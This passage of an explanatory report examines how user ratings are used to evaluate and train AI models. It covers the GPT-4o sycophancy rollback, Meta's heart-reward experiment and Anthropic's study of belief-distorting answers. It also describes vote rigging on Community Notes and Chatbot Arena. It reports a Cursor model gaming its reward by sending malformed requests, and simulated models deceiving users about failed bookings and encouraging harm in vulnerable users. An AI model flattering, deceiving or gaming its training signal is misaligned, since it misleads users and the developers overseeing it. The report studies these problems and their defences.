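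A company could compensate by making the check stricter. To keep the chance of a bad draft getting through in ten tries to 10%, the check could wrongly pass only about 1% of bad drafts each time, and it would probably reject more good ones as well. The company could instead add a separate final check that the AI can't retry. If that check also wrongly passes 10% of bad drafts, independently of the first, the chance of a bad draft getting through falls from 65% to 6.5%.

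The Community Writer has a more careful rule for the check that compares a note's sources with screenshots of the post. If a note fails this check, the software runs it three more times, and the note must pass all three. These reruns raise the total chance of passing to only 10.1% for a bad note with a 10% chance on each run, but to 97% for a good note with a 90% chance. If one pass in four runs were enough, the bad note would have a 34% chance.

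Repeated attempts also make it more likely that a poor note will win approval by luck. If each version has a 10% chance, the chance that at least one of five versions succeeds is 41%. Because X sets a high bar for changing notes already rated helpful, a note approved by luck is likely to keep that status, although it can still lose it if later raters dislike the note.

### How to test a rerun rule fairly

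Comparing first and second attempts can also make reruns look worse than they are, the opposite of the effect of regression to the mean. The Community Writer tries again after one hour and after three hours if its note on a post hasn't yet become helpful, and submits the new note only if it differs meaningfully from the first. In June 2026, revisions became helpful on 5.7% of the posts where one was submitted, compared with 7.9% to 10.5% for first attempts. But revisions were submitted only on posts where the first note hadn't succeeded, and those posts were probably harder.

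A fair test needs a random holdout. Whenever an output's score falls below the threshold, the company assigns it at random to one of three groups:

- It leaves the output as it is.
- It has the AI write a new version without seeing the votes or comments.
- It has the AI write a new version using the feedback.

New raters then judge the outputs in all three groups. If the low scores were only bad luck, the scores of the outputs left alone will recover as much as the others. In the example with the product summaries, all three groups would score about 70%, and the company would see that the rerun had achieved nothing. The difference between the first two groups measures the benefit of a second try, and the difference between the last two measures the benefit of the feedback.

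The raters should be people who haven't seen an earlier version, since they may favor a version that adopts their own suggestion. Each version also needs the same number of ratings. Li and Bakker ran an AI note writer on X for three months and compared its notes with human ones on the same posts. The AI could write only after enough users had flagged a post, so its notes usually arrived later and got a median of 22 ratings, compared with 51 for human notes. X showed 13.1% of the AI's notes and 18.0% of the human ones, but the unequal number of ratings makes it hard to tell from these figures which notes were better.

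Recalculating the scores using only people who had rated every note on a post put the AI slightly ahead, at 0.21 compared with 0.18. This removed the differences between raters, but someone who reads two notes may judge the second by what they learned from the first. Showing each rater only one note, chosen at random, avoids that problem.

De and colleagues suggest carrying votes forward from one version to the next. They would use people who rated both versions to estimate how everyone else's opinion would have changed. This would help new versions reach ten ratings sooner, but people who rate both versions may differ from those who don't. A company could check the estimates against the new ratings from its test.

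The test should count every output that triggered a rerun, even if the AI never produced an acceptable version. It should also include an independent accuracy check on a sample, since a new version can gain votes by becoming less truthful.

X could run such a test more easily than most companies because it controls both the AI that revises the notes and the website that shows them to raters. That AI, the Community Writer, wrote 52% of the notes that reached helpful status in June 2026. X would need about 350 outputs in each group, each with one fresh rating, to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in approval from 60% to 70%.

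## What happens when ratings train or approve the next model?

A bad rerun affects only one answer, but training a model on ratings changes the answers everyone gets, including people who never vote. In April 2025, OpenAI trained GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT at the time, on user ratings and then cited users' approval as a reason to release the updated model.

### The GPT-4o update

To train a chat model, OpenAI has it write answers, scores them with several *reward signals* and adjusts the model so that high-scoring answers become more likely. The signals include whether an answer is correct, whether it is safe and whether users like it. The weight on each signal shapes how the model behaves. The April update added a signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down votes. It also changed how the model used its memory of each user and brought in fresher data.

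Before the launch, OpenAI's automated tests generally looked good, and the small group of users in the A/B test seemed to like the new model. But some of the staff who try out each model by hand thought its behaviour "felt" slightly off. OpenAI had no launch test for *sycophancy*, which Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* describes as the pursuit of human approval, often through flattery or agreement, in place of better answers. The company weighed its testers' impressions against the favourable results and decided to launch the model.

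The release began on Thursday, April 24, and reached all users the next day. The new model flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI spent the weekend watching usage and feedback. By Sunday it had seen enough to change the system prompt, and on Monday, April 28, it began rolling back the release. User feedback therefore helped reveal the problem, although OpenAI doesn't say how much of that feedback came from thumbs votes.

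OpenAI wrote that nobody had explicitly flagged sycophancy during hands-on testing. But a New York Times investigation, summarised in The Decoder's *OpenAI's drive to make ChatGPT more agreeable left it validating user delusions*, reported that the team responsible for the model's tone had found it too sycophantic and warned against releasing it. The newspaper also reported that this version had won the A/B tests because users came back more often, so thumbs votes may have been only part of the case for launching it. In both accounts, favourable user data outweighed the objections of people who had used the model. The March version that OpenAI restored also had sycophancy problems.

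### What caused the flattery?

OpenAI states as fact that it added the thumbs signal and that it launched the model because users in the test liked it, but it is less certain why the model became sycophantic. Its "early assessment" was that several changes that had each looked beneficial alone had together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. It thought the thumbs votes had "likely" amplified the shift. In some cases memory also made the flattery worse, but OpenAI had no evidence that this was widespread. It didn't publish a test of the same update without the thumbs signal, so outsiders can't tell how much of the flattery came from the votes.

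Changes that are harmless on their own can add up. Suppose the main signal scores an honest answer 0.8 and a flattering one 0.6. Two new signals each score the honest answer 0.5 and the flattering one 0.9, and each gets a weight of 20%.

| Signals in use | Honest answer | Flattering answer |
|---|---|---|
| Main signal only | 0.80 | 0.60 |
| Main signal and one new signal | 0.74 | 0.66 |
| Main signal and both new signals | 0.68 | 0.72 |

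A team that tested each new signal separately would find that training still favoured the honest answer, but training with both signals favours flattery. This example illustrates OpenAI's explanation but doesn't confirm it, because some of OpenAI's other changes weren't reward signals.

The A/B test was a weak check on the thumbs signal. If people give more thumbs-up to flattery, a model trained on thumbs will flatter more and then do better in a test that counts thumbs. Random assignment allows a fair comparison of how much users approve of two versions, but it can't show whether their approval is deserved.

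Besides the power to block launches over bad behaviour, OpenAI promised to add sycophancy tests to its launch process, give more weight to hands-on testing and sometimes let volunteers try a model before release. It had not announced the April update in advance because it expected the effects to be subtle. It promised to announce future updates, even subtle ones, and to list their known limitations.

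### What OpenAI has said since

OpenAI still trains part of ChatGPT on users' preferences. In August 2025, OpenAI's *What we’re optimizing ChatGPT for* (2025) said the company had "changed how we use feedback", but didn't explain how. Three days later, OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) described a router, software that chooses which model answers each message. OpenAI continuously trains the router on signals including how often users prefer a response and when they switch models.

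In October 2025, OpenAI added tests for emotional reliance and for conversations with people who show signs of delusion or mania. It built them around cases that its models didn't yet handle well.

In a 2026 talk, OpenAI engineer Stuart Sy described a different use of ratings. His team pools them with support tickets, social media posts and complaints that a language model extracts from the chats of people who have opted in to training. The extracted complaints made two to three times as much feedback usable, according to Arize, which sells monitoring software and has an interest in promoting such systems. In one case, a coding agent started from a screenshot of a badly displayed image, found similar complaints, traced the fault and proposed a repair. Sy argued that a fault counts as solved only when complaints about it fall and the product's own measurements improve. A complaint leads to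 an investigation before anyone changes the product, which leaves less room for flattery than using ratings as a reward does. OpenAI hasn't said in any of these accounts how much weight thumbs votes now carry in training.

### Meta's experiment with hearts

OpenAI changed several things at once, but Han and colleagues at Meta trained three versions of a Llama chat model that differed only in the weight given during training to a reward model for love reactions. These are the hearts that users leave on about one message in a thousand.

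The team chose hearts over thumbs because hearts were more closely linked to whether new users stayed. A 10-percentage-point rise in a person's first-day rate of giving hearts was associated with 8% higher odds of still using Meta AI in the second week. The same rise was associated with 5% higher odds for thumbs-up and 7% lower odds for thumbs-down. These are correlations, and people who already like a chatbot may be more likely both to give hearts and to return.

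To build the reward model, the team trained a small language model on a million Meta AI messages, 100,000 of which had a heart, to predict whether a message had received one. Every message without a heart counted as a negative example, even though nearly all good answers get no heart. Given one new message with a heart and one without, the reward model scored the one with the heart higher 85% of the time. It was poor at telling true answers from false ones.

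Users give hearts and thumbs to single answers, while the standard training method uses comparisons between two answers to the same prompt. The team tested how much this matters on a public set of comparisons. They randomly discarded one answer from each pair, labelled the other good or bad, and trained a reward model on these labels. It was only about 3% less accurate at picking the better answer than a model trained on whole pairs. A model trained on real votes would probably do worse, because users choose which answers to rate, whereas every pair in this test had a label.

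The reward model predicted hearts very well. The team had already compared ten earlier versions of the chat model in A/B tests. It gave each version the same 10,000 prompts, averaged the reward model's scores and compared the averages with the changes in real users' hearts. The correlation was 0.95, where 1 is a perfect match. Han and colleagues suggest using these predictions to block, before release, any new version that would get fewer hearts, provided that the company checks helpfulness, accuracy and safety separately. But nobody had trained those ten versions to earn hearts, and a version trained to do so might get them in ways that have little to do with quality.

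In the main experiment, all three versions had a weight of 0.7 on helpfulness and 0.3 on safety.

| | Hearts weight 0 | Hearts weight 0.1 | Hearts weight 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hearts from real users | Baseline | +9.7% | +28% |
| Reward model's average score for hearts | 0.0221 | 0.0260 | 0.0293 |
| Helpfulness score | 1.53 | 1.46 | 1.28 |
| Safety violations on test prompts | 11.4% | 12.8% | 12.7% |
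| False refusals on test prompts | 14.9% | 13.8% | 14.6% |
| Responses containing "bye" | 0.72% | 2.0% | 2.8% |

Each version answered about a million prompts from real users. The 28% gain means roughly 128 hearts per 100,000 messages, up from 100. The 9.7% gain is much less certain, with a 95% interval from 0.7% to 19%.

The helpfulness score fell by about 5% at the lower weight and 16% at the higher one. That score comes from another reward model, trained on expert annotators' judgements, so the drop suggests that experts would like the answers less but doesn't directly show that users got less help. Safety violations rose by just over one percentage point at both weights.

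In the training data, messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as average to get a heart, because people often leave one at the end of a pleasant chat. Training on hearts therefore rewarded the model for ending chats. It answered one greeting by telling the user how nice it had been to chat. At the higher weight, it kept saying goodbye to a user typing gibberish, and phrases like "bye, sending love!" became common. Both versions trained on hearts also asked about half as many follow-up questions as the baseline.

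Anyone who counted only hearts would have released the version with the most farewells. The researchers also read the responses and judged the lower weight a healthier balance. Hearts increased most in role-play, relationship support and casual companionship, and the clearest change in the writing was a more cheerful tone. Some users may well have wanted that tone, but it wouldn't help someone who needed a correct answer.

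### Do users approve of answers that could harm them?

Users can easily tell when they get an unwanted goodbye, but Anthropic's *Who's in Charge?* looked for conversations in which they might not notice the harm.

The researchers ran the classifier described earlier over 1.5 million Claude conversations, looking for cases where the AI could distort a user's beliefs, values or actions, for example by calling a partner "toxic". The most common severe problem, the potential to distort beliefs, appeared in fewer than one in a thousand conversations.

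Those conversations had no votes attached. In the separate set of rated interactions described earlier, conversations with moderate or severe potential of this kind had approval rates above the 79.8% average. The pattern held across subject areas, so a tendency to vote more generously on relationship advice than on computer code can't fully explain it.

The comparison has two large gaps. Each vote applied to a whole conversation, so a user might have voted for ten good answers despite one bad one. The researchers also couldn't see how the same people would have rated a more careful reply. Someone who asks an AI to settle a quarrel may be grateful for any attentive answer, whether or not it takes sides. The study therefore doesn't show that distorting answers cause approval, but it suggests that users don't reliably vote them down, which is already a problem for a company that trains on the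 votes.

Another test looked at whether a reward model would favour distorting answers. The researchers had Claude Opus 4.5 write 3,600 prompts designed to invite such answers and kept the 360 most likely to do so. Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote 32 answers to each. An Anthropic reward model, trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers, then picked the best answer from larger and larger samples. The share of distorting answers among its picks hardly changed as the samples grew. The reward model therefore didn't show the strong preference that the raw votes might suggest, but it didn't steer Claude away from these answers either. The prompts were artificial, and the language model that graded the answers sometimes judged similar ones differently.

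### One kind of answer for most users, another for a few

Training on votes can also produce a model that behaves well with nearly everyone. Williams, Carroll and colleagues showed this in simulations before the GPT-4o episode, in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024). They used Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model with safety training, and had other language models play the users. In each round, they collected conversations, labelled the best-rated and worst-rated, and trained the model on those labels.

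They built four settings in which a bad answer could earn a thumbs-up:

- A user of a therapy chatbot wanted encouragement to do something harmful, such as taking drugs.
- A user asked an assistant to book a ticket, and the booking tool failed without the user seeing the error.
- A user was unsure whether to try something harmful, such as smoking.
- A user asked political questions that revealed strong views.

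Within a few rounds, the model was encouraging drug use, reporting bookings it hadn't made, leaving out the risks of harmful choices and agreeing with extreme opinions.

Next, the researchers had only some of the therapy users reward harmful encouragement. They gave the model a short description of each user that hinted at whether the person was easily led or independent. Even when only 2% of users rewarded harmful encouragement, the model learned to give it to those users and still gave everyone else appropriate advice. It did so even when the descriptions didn't reveal that the vulnerable users were gullible.

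A company would have trouble seeing this harm in its ratings. Suppose 98% of users approve of 80% of their answers both before and after the training. The other 2% approve of 40% at first, and 90% once the model starts to encourage their harmful habits. Overall approval rises from 79.2% to 80.2%, which looks like a small improvement. Splitting the votes by group wouldn't reveal the problem either, because approval rose among the people at risk.

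Williams and colleagues tried two remedies. The first was to mix ordinary safety examples into the training data. Even when these made up as much as 75% of the data, they did little to reduce the harm, but they improved the model's scores on public tests for sycophancy and toxicity, so the model looked safer than it was. Without the safety examples, these scores often didn't change after the harmful training, and in the 2% case none of them changed.

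The second remedy was to have GPT-4o-mini remove harmful conversations from the training data. This often helped. In the booking setting, however, the model stopped lying about failed bookings and began talking users out of booking, for example by asking whether they really wanted to visit New York in such weather. This was harder for the filter to recognise as harmful.

The researchers chose what the simulated users would reward, and they acknowledge that some of the behaviour was unrealistic. The experiment therefore shows what training can do if a few people reward harmful answers, but not how many real users reward them. The effect also appeared in Google's Gemma 2 models, the largest of which had 27 billion parameters. Nobody has repeated the experiment on real users, and doing so would be hard to justify.

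Ratings from paid annotators carry less of this risk. A model usually has no information about the annotator who will judge its answer, so it can't learn to treat gullible annotators differently. A chatbot that remembers its users has much more information it could use to do this.

### Adding other rewards, or setting limits

Experts who spoke to Fortune (2025) after the GPT-4o rollback saw no easy fix for sycophancy. They thought small changes might help, but that a full solution would require companies to change how they develop and train models.

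Developers can keep using votes in training and add a second reward. For GPT-5, OpenAI scored answers for sycophancy and used that score in training. On a fixed set of test messages, the sycophancy score fell from 0.145 for GPT-4o to 0.052 for GPT-5's main model. In early A/B tests, sycophantic answers were 69% less common among free users and 75% less common among paying users. If the scorer used in training also produced these figures, part of the fall could come from the model learning that scorer's particular criteria. Even so, the change appears large, and OpenAI says that retraining affects a model's behaviour more than a new system prompt does.

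Adding a second reward isn't always enough. In Meta's experiment, Han and colleagues used a separate safety reward, but safety still got slightly worse. They had noticed that the reward model for hearts penalised justified refusals, and filtering the training data helped only a little. They also used different prompts for each reward, so the model got no reward for helpfulness on the prompts where it was learning to earn hearts.

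They suggest setting a minimum level of helpfulness instead of adding the scores together. Suppose someone asks how long to bake a loaf. A useful reply scores 8 out of 10 for helpfulness and has a 2% chance of getting a heart, while an affectionate goodbye scores 1 and has a 12% chance. If each percentage point adds w points, the totals are 8 + 2w and 1 + 12w, so the goodbye scores higher whenever w is above 0.7. If a reply must score at least 6 for helpfulness before its hearts count, the goodbye scores lower whatever the value of w. When a user has just written "thanks, that's all", a goodbye is a sensible reply and could meet the minimum. The method still depends on a helpfulness score that can't be gamed.

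### Waiting before asking for a verdict

Flattery may please a user today but harm them over the following month. In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, its first statement after the rollback, OpenAI attributed the model's sycophancy to focusing too much on short-term feedback and promised to give heavy weight to long-term satisfaction.

The choice of long-term measure matters. People may return to a chatbot because it is useful, but also because it always agrees with them. In August 2025, OpenAI played down time spent in ChatGPT as a measure of success, but said it looked at whether people returned each day, week or month. Yet if the New York Times report is right, the sycophantic GPT-4o looked so good because of its return rates.

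Asking users about results would be better. A company could ask the baker the next day how the bread turned out, when she would know far more than when she read the recipe. But many people wouldn't reply, and advice about a career or a marriage might take months to judge, by which time the company would probably have replaced the model. Han and colleagues also warn that long-term signals such as retention are much harder to predict from individual responses than hearts are.

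*Who's in Charge?* proposes training on long-term outcomes too, and suggests an AI could check in with its users periodically. A check-in could reveal some regrets the original vote missed, although it would work less well for people who still believe what the AI told them. In the Anthropic data, most users who had acted on false beliefs expressed no regret.

### Learning from only part of a complaint

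A company can also be more selective about what it learns from feedback. Li, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *Different Feedback, Different Updates*, use a language model to split each written reply into its separate points and compare each point with the original request. Suppose the baker replies that the recipe has too much salt, that she wants the weights in grams, and that she would also like a poem for her shop window. The method sorts these into three groups:

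- *Fix*: something that every correct answer must get right, such as the amount of salt. The model learns to do this by default.
- *Spec*: something that suits some correct answers but isn't always necessary, such as weights in grams. A second component learns when to suggest it.
- *Null*: something that gives no useful lesson about the original request, such as the poem. The model learns nothing from it.

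In one set of real conversations, only 19% of the points were fixes, 43% were optional refinements, and 38% contained nothing a model could learn from. A company that trained a model on everything users wrote would therefore make many one-off requests part of the model's usual behavior.

The researchers used the real feedback to train Ministral3-14B, a fairly small model. Its score on IFEval, a test of following explicit instructions, rose from 65.9% to 69.7%. When they trained the default behaviour on fixes and refinements together, the score reached only 67.6%. The gain matters because Liu and colleagues' earlier experiment, which trained models on all kinds of complaints, may have made them worse at following instructions. Answers to users' own questions improved much less. The share that a reward model scored above the original answers rose by about one percentage point.

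Real feedback was also much less useful than simulated feedback. It was specific and clear enough to act on in about half of the real tasks, compared with 97% of the simulated ones. Tests with simulated users may therefore make learning from complaints look easier than it is.

Li and colleagues didn't test whether their method prevents sycophancy. If a user wrongly insists that a correct answer is false, the complaint looks like a valid correction, and the language model sorting the feedback has to recognise the user's mistake. The method also needs text to sort, so it can't use a thumbs-down alone.

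### Retraining every few hours

Coding tools can learn from whether programmers keep the code a model writes. This is a more demanding test than whether users click a heart, because programmers have to work with the code they keep, and bad code often fails quickly. Cursor, the AI code editor described earlier, uses this kind of signal to retrain its Composer model in cycles of about five hours.

A technical advantage of the short cycle is that the responses used for training come from the current model or one very close to it, so their ratings show how users react to its present behaviour. According to Jackson and colleagues, training on older responses would make the model more likely to take a habit past the point where it helps.

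Composer still avoided bad scores, both by asking clarifying questions and by sending malformed requests. It reads files and runs commands by sending requests to another program. The team at first discarded any example with a malformed request, so those attempts never counted against Composer, and it began sending them on tasks where it was likely to fail. The team fixed this by treating malformed requests as failures.

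Jackson and colleagues argue that a model has a harder time getting away with this kind of cheating when real people use it, because they notice that their work isn't getting done, so each trick works like a bug report. That is plausible when a tool fails to edit the code, but less so when the code has a hidden security hole, which a programmer may happily keep for months. In the GPT-4o test, users liked the behaviour that OpenAI later had to withdraw.

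A five-hour cycle also leaves little time for people to try each version. Cursor runs automated tests before every release, but OpenAI's automated tests had looked good too, and the doubts came from staff who had spent time with the model. A company that retrains this often could keep an older version and have staff regularly check how far new versions have drifted from it.

Cursor reports that after it trained its autocomplete tool, Tab, on users' responses, the new version made 21% fewer suggestions and users accepted them at a 28% higher rate. Since 0.79 × 1.28 is about 1.01, programmers accepted roughly as many suggestions as before while seeing a fifth fewer. The choice of measure matters because the acceptance rate would also rise if Tab offered only the most obvious completions, but the number of accepted suggestions would then probably fall.

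Users usually respond to an edit Composer suggests within an hour. Jackson and colleagues expect coding agents to take on longer jobs, with users checking in only every few hours. Feedback will then be scarcer, but users will be judging a finished piece of work instead of a single edit.

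## Can a small organised group steer the ratings?

When ratings can lead a developer to roll back or retrain a model, people who want a particular outcome have a reason to vote together. They don't need many votes, because few other people vote. Suppose a chatbot has a million conversations in a day and receives 1,000 votes, 800 of them positive. If another 300 people agree to give one thumbs-down each, their votes cover only 0.03% of the conversations but make up 23% of the new total of 1,300, and the approval rate falls from 80% to 62%.

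With c coordinated votes, N conversations and a response rate r, the group's share of the total is

c / (c + r·N)

If 10% of conversations received a vote, votes from the same 300 people would make up only 0.3% of the total. Sorting votes by topic helps a company find faults, but it also gives the group more influence. On a topic that normally gets 20 votes a day, 300 coordinated votes would be 94% of the total. Even fewer votes can set off a sensitive alarm. The large company in the earlier example expects 1,000 thumbs-down a day and acts above 1,095, so about 100 extra would be enough on an ordinary day.

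Training on votes carries a similar risk. *LLM Hypnosis* (Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues, 2025) showed that feedback from a single user can make lasting changes to a model trained on it.

### Three explanations for the same spike

Suppose 300 extra thumbs-down arrive in one afternoon. They may come from *brigading*, in which a group votes together to move a score, whether or not the votes reflect its members' opinions. They may also come from a sincere campaign by users who dislike a change and have encouraged one another to say so, or from unconnected users who all encountered the same fault at once. A chart of daily votes looks the same in all three cases, but the company should discount the brigade's votes, consider what the campaigners want and repair the fault.

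| | Hostile brigade | Sincere campaign | Sudden failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Did the voters coordinate? | Yes | Yes | No |
| Do the votes reflect real experience? | Often not | Yes | Yes |
| Unhappy users in a random sample | No more than usual | Depends how widely others agree | More, if the fault is common |
| Can staff reproduce the problem? | Usually not | Sometimes, but it may be a matter of taste | Usually |

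Surveying users at random helps the company identify a common fault. If the chatbot has a million users and the company questions 1,000 of them, it will probably reach none of the 300 organised voters, while a fault that spoils 5% of answers would turn up about 50 times. But the company can't use the sample to tell a brigade from a small sincere campaign, and it would also miss a real fault that affected only 300 people. An organised campaign may also reflect a real fault, since users often start one because something has broken.

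The clearest examples of organised voting come from Community Notes. CJR's *Get Noted* (2025) describes Shadow of Ezra, a Telegram channel with more than 160,000 subscribers. The channel had claimed on X that Jacqueline Kennedy used "vitamin B" as a code for methamphetamine. A note disputing this earned "helpful" status about three hours after it was proposed. The channel then asked its subscribers to rate the note as not helpful, and about a day later the note lost that status. CJR found at least twenty similar requests from this channel and one other. The timing suggests that the request worked, but nearly a third of the displayed notes in Chuai and colleagues' study later disappeared, so this one might have disappeared anyway.

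In a much smaller case, the news site Indicator found five accounts that worked together during the 2024 British election to protect posts by the prime minister, Rishi Sunak, and other Conservatives. They voted down 97% of the corrective notes on 84 posts and wrote notes saying that no correction was needed, sometimes in identical words. An unusually high share of the corrective notes on those posts lost their helpful status. Indicator couldn't establish who ran the accounts, and it acknowledges that their arguments weren't always wrong. Five sincere Conservatives who agreed on which notes to vote down could have produced a similar record.

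### The campaign to keep GPT-4o

ChatGPT users, some of whom had become attached to GPT-4o, organised openly to get the model back. OpenAI removed it when releasing GPT-5 in August 2025, then restored it for paying subscribers after strong protests, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI is retiring GPT-4o and three other legacy models tomorrow* (2026).

OpenAI (2026) attributes the reversal to "clear feedback" from some Plus and Pro subscribers. They wanted more time to move work such as creative brainstorming to another model and preferred GPT-4o's warmth and conversational style. The company couldn't have learned any of this from a thumbs-down on a GPT-5 answer. OpenAI says the feedback also shaped GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, which offered more support for creative work, a choice of styles such as "Friendly", and controls for warmth and enthusiasm.

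The reprieve lasted about six months. On January 29, 2026, OpenAI announced that it would remove GPT-4o from ChatGPT on February 13, saying that the improvements were in place and only 0.1% of users still chose the model each day. Business and education customers could keep using it in their custom chatbots until April 3, according to OpenAI's *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models*. Outside developers could still build on it at the time.

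If the 0.1% figure counts all users and only one in 20 had a plan that included GPT-4o, then 2% of those who could choose the model did so. For a product with 100 million daily users, even 0.1% would be 100,000 people. The figure also dates from after OpenAI had spent months making the newer models more appealing to this group, so it doesn't measure support in August.

If OpenAI had acted only on views held by a large share of users, it might never have restored GPT-4o, and a filter for coordinated complaints might have discarded the campaign's. The campaigners were sincere, but that didn't settle what OpenAI should do, because the company had already had to withdraw one update to the model they liked for being too eager to please. OpenAI gave them more time with the model and adopted some of what they liked about it, but didn't keep it indefinitely.

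### Simulated attacks on Community Notes

Bridging should be harder to manipulate than a simple count, because a note needs support from people who usually disagree. Truong and colleagues tested this in November 2025 by adding manipulation to the simulations described earlier. The simulations had 20,000 notes, 10,750 raters and about 1.84 million ratings, spread as unevenly as they are on X.

Some of the simulated raters were "bad": they rated poor notes honestly, but swapped their "helpful" and "not helpful" ratings when a note was helpful enough to publish. In one set of simulations, the bad raters targeted every good note, without coordinating. Once they made up about 12% of all raters and swapped their ratings consistently, the system published only unhelpful notes. If they swapped their ratings only about 70% of the time, more than 20% of raters had to be bad to produce the same result.

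In other simulations, the bad raters coordinated against good notes from one side of the viewpoint scale. The targeted notes began to do worse than the rest when about 5% of raters were bad. At about 20%, no helpful targeted notes were published. The share of targeted notes published fell from about 20% to 1%, while notes from the other side were barely affected. These results assume that honest raters aren't polarised and rate notes from both sides equally often. Changing those two assumptions lowered the share of bad raters needed to suppress 90% of the helpful targeted notes, in the worst case to 5%.

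X filters out people whose early ratings often differ from the provisional results, which should remove bad raters. The filter caught most uncoordinated bad raters when they were rare. At about 12%, they changed the results, so the filter treated their ratings as accurate. Against coordinated groups, most of the raters it removed were honest, and switching it off made little difference to the error rates.

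Several assumptions make the simulated attackers stronger than real ones. The simulated attackers always know which notes are good enough to publish, whereas real people would misjudge some. The simulation also uses a single viewpoint scale with two equal groups, and X's basic rule for deciding what to publish. The 12% figure comes from one run at each setting, while the results for targeted notes are averages of 100 runs.

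The simulation is based on X data from 1,153,498 raters, so 12% would be about 138,000 people, which is not a small group. But the simulated bad raters came across notes at random, while a real group can choose one note and rate it together. The typical human-written note in De and colleagues' data had 23 raters, and three people are 13% of that. The percentages are therefore a better guide to what it takes to break the whole system than to what it takes to suppress one note.

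In real ratings too, a few people can have a lot of influence, even if they aren't trying to manipulate anything. *Hyperactive Minority Alter the Stability of Community Notes* reran X's code without the ten most active of about 1.3 million raters. Of the 152,565 notes that had been visible to the public, 4,587 (3%) lost that status. Another 7,768 notes were no longer rated "not helpful". The paper suggests limiting how much each person's activity counts. That could also keep good notes from the public, because those ten people had helped thousands of notes become visible, and presumably many of them were good.

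### How X has responded

*Gaming Consensus* (Selvam, Baxter and colleagues, 2026) comes close to giving X's view, since four of the seven researchers work on Community Notes. They describe the Truong simulations as complementary to their own work and don't dispute the results. They examine the opposite question, whether a coordinated group could get a poor note published by making it look as if people with opposing views agreed on it.

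The researchers found that a small organised group could steer the ratings. Using X's historical data, they estimated that fewer than ten extra ratings per note could lift up to 10.7% of notes with below-median scores over the publication threshold. This did not work for any note that already scored low enough to count as "not helpful". They put the cost at about $30 a note, nearly all of it for maintaining accounts with verified phone numbers. In rare cases, a "not helpful" rating could raise a note's score, which the researchers consider undesirable.

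These estimates cover only the core scoring method. X also has other safeguards:

- It looks for accounts that repeatedly vote together, and it can drop their ratings.
- It recalculates scores without the most active 0.1% of raters. Notes that then score too low have to gather more ratings.
- It requires at least four "helpful" ratings from each side of the viewpoint scale.
- It recalculates scores using only ratings that X itself asked contributors to give. If the result differs too much from the ordinary score, X doesn't show the note as helpful.

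X added the last safeguard because of this research. It works because a group can choose which note to rate but not whom X will ask. If X asked 1% of contributors about each note, a group would need about 100 times as many accounts to get the same number of votes into the sample, raising the estimated cost from $30 to about $3,000. People can still rate whatever they like, so X doesn't lose their ratings.

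Most of these safeguards can only delay or block a note, so they make it harder to publish a bad note but do little for a good one that a group has voted down, which is the problem in the Truong simulations and in both real cases. Dropping the ratings of accounts that vote together could help if X can identify them, but five accounts that coordinate for a few weeks around an election leave much less evidence than a group that works together for years.

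### Rigged votes on Chatbot Arena

AI companies have a commercial reason to care about votes on Chatbot Arena, now called Arena. Visitors to this website type a request, see answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. The site combines the votes into a public ranking. Hiding the names is meant to stop people from voting for a favourite company.

In *Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards*, Huang, Nasr and colleagues (2025) could identify, more than 95% of the time, which model had written an answer. They then added dishonest votes to an offline copy of the ranking built from about 1.7 million real votes. Moving the second-placed model to first took 696 votes, and moving the fifth-placed model to first took 3,127. Models at the bottom had fewer votes and were easier to move. It took 381 votes to lift the lowest one they studied by four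 places.

Because the site chooses the models at random, casting those 696 votes would have taken about 45,000 comparisons, most of them without the target model. *Improving Your Model Ranking on Chatbot Arena by Vote Rigging* (Min, Pang and colleagues, 2025) showed that random selection gives less protection than this suggests. The site calculates all the scores together, so a vote between two other models can also affect the target's rank. In the paper's simulations, a few hundred votes were enough to improve a model's position.

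Both teams told the site's operators about the problem in late summer 2024, before publishing. The operators already blocked bots, limited how fast people could vote, looked for malicious users and discarded votes when an answer revealed the model's name. While working with Huang and colleagues, they began to add logins and reCAPTCHA, a test meant to tell people from software. They also said they knew of no attempts to manipulate the ranking. According to Arena's *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, the site lists a public model only after its rating has stabilised, which takes at least 1,000 votes. This rule protects new models from the first few dozen voters, but the lowest model in the simulation already had 2,443 votes.

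Min and colleagues also tried discarding votes for the weaker model whenever past votes gave the stronger one more than a 70% chance of winning. Their best methods of rigging still moved a model up six or seven places, compared with nine or ten under a much looser filter. The filter would also seriously harm honest voting, because when one model has a 75% chance of beating another, it would discard the votes of the quarter of honest voters who prefer the weaker one. If the stronger model then got worse after a faulty update, the filter would remove the votes that revealed the fault.

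### What other defences cost

Identity checks stop one person from voting through hundreds of accounts. X requires a phone number from a trusted carrier, and a stricter rule would shut out some honest contributors. Huang and colleagues warn that people may also use a site differently once they have to log in. A chatbot company usually knows its users' accounts already, but tying votes more closely to identity could discourage complaints about answers on health or money. Identity checks also don't stop 300 real people from voting together. Shadow of Ezra didn't need fake accounts because it asked its subscribers for help.

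Rate limits restrict how often each account can vote. If Arena allowed 50 comparisons a day, a group would need 900 accounts to make the simulation's 45,000 comparisons in one day, and a single account would need 900 days. A limit low enough to be effective also affects honest enthusiasts. Huang and colleagues mention the median user's activity as a possible limit, which would restrict the busier half of honest users. Such limits matter less for thumbs votes, because 300 people need to vote only once each.

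Reputation systems, such as X's filter, give less weight to people with a poor voting record. The Truong simulations show that if the filter judges records by agreement with the majority, a large enough group can define what counts as a good record. A company could instead test raters on answers it has already checked, such as a recipe with a known error. But most chatbot users vote too rarely to build up a record either way, so treating newcomers as untrustworthy would exclude almost everyone's votes.

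Troll detection looks for users whose votes form an unusual pattern. Huang and colleagues compare each person's votes with those of ordinary users and flag anyone whose pattern would arise by chance less than 1% of the time. In a community of 100,000 honest voters, that would flag about 1,000 of them. If there were also 300 manipulators and the test caught them all, more than three quarters of the people flagged would be honest. Some of these honest users would have good reasons for voting unusually, such as using the chatbot in a language it handles badly.

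Manipulators can also use the published scores to learn how to look ordinary. The researchers found that adding random errors to the public ranking made them easier to catch, but also made the ranking less accurate for everyone else. They conclude that defences can make manipulation more expensive but can't stop someone with enough money, who could hire real people to vote.

### Limiting what each voter can change

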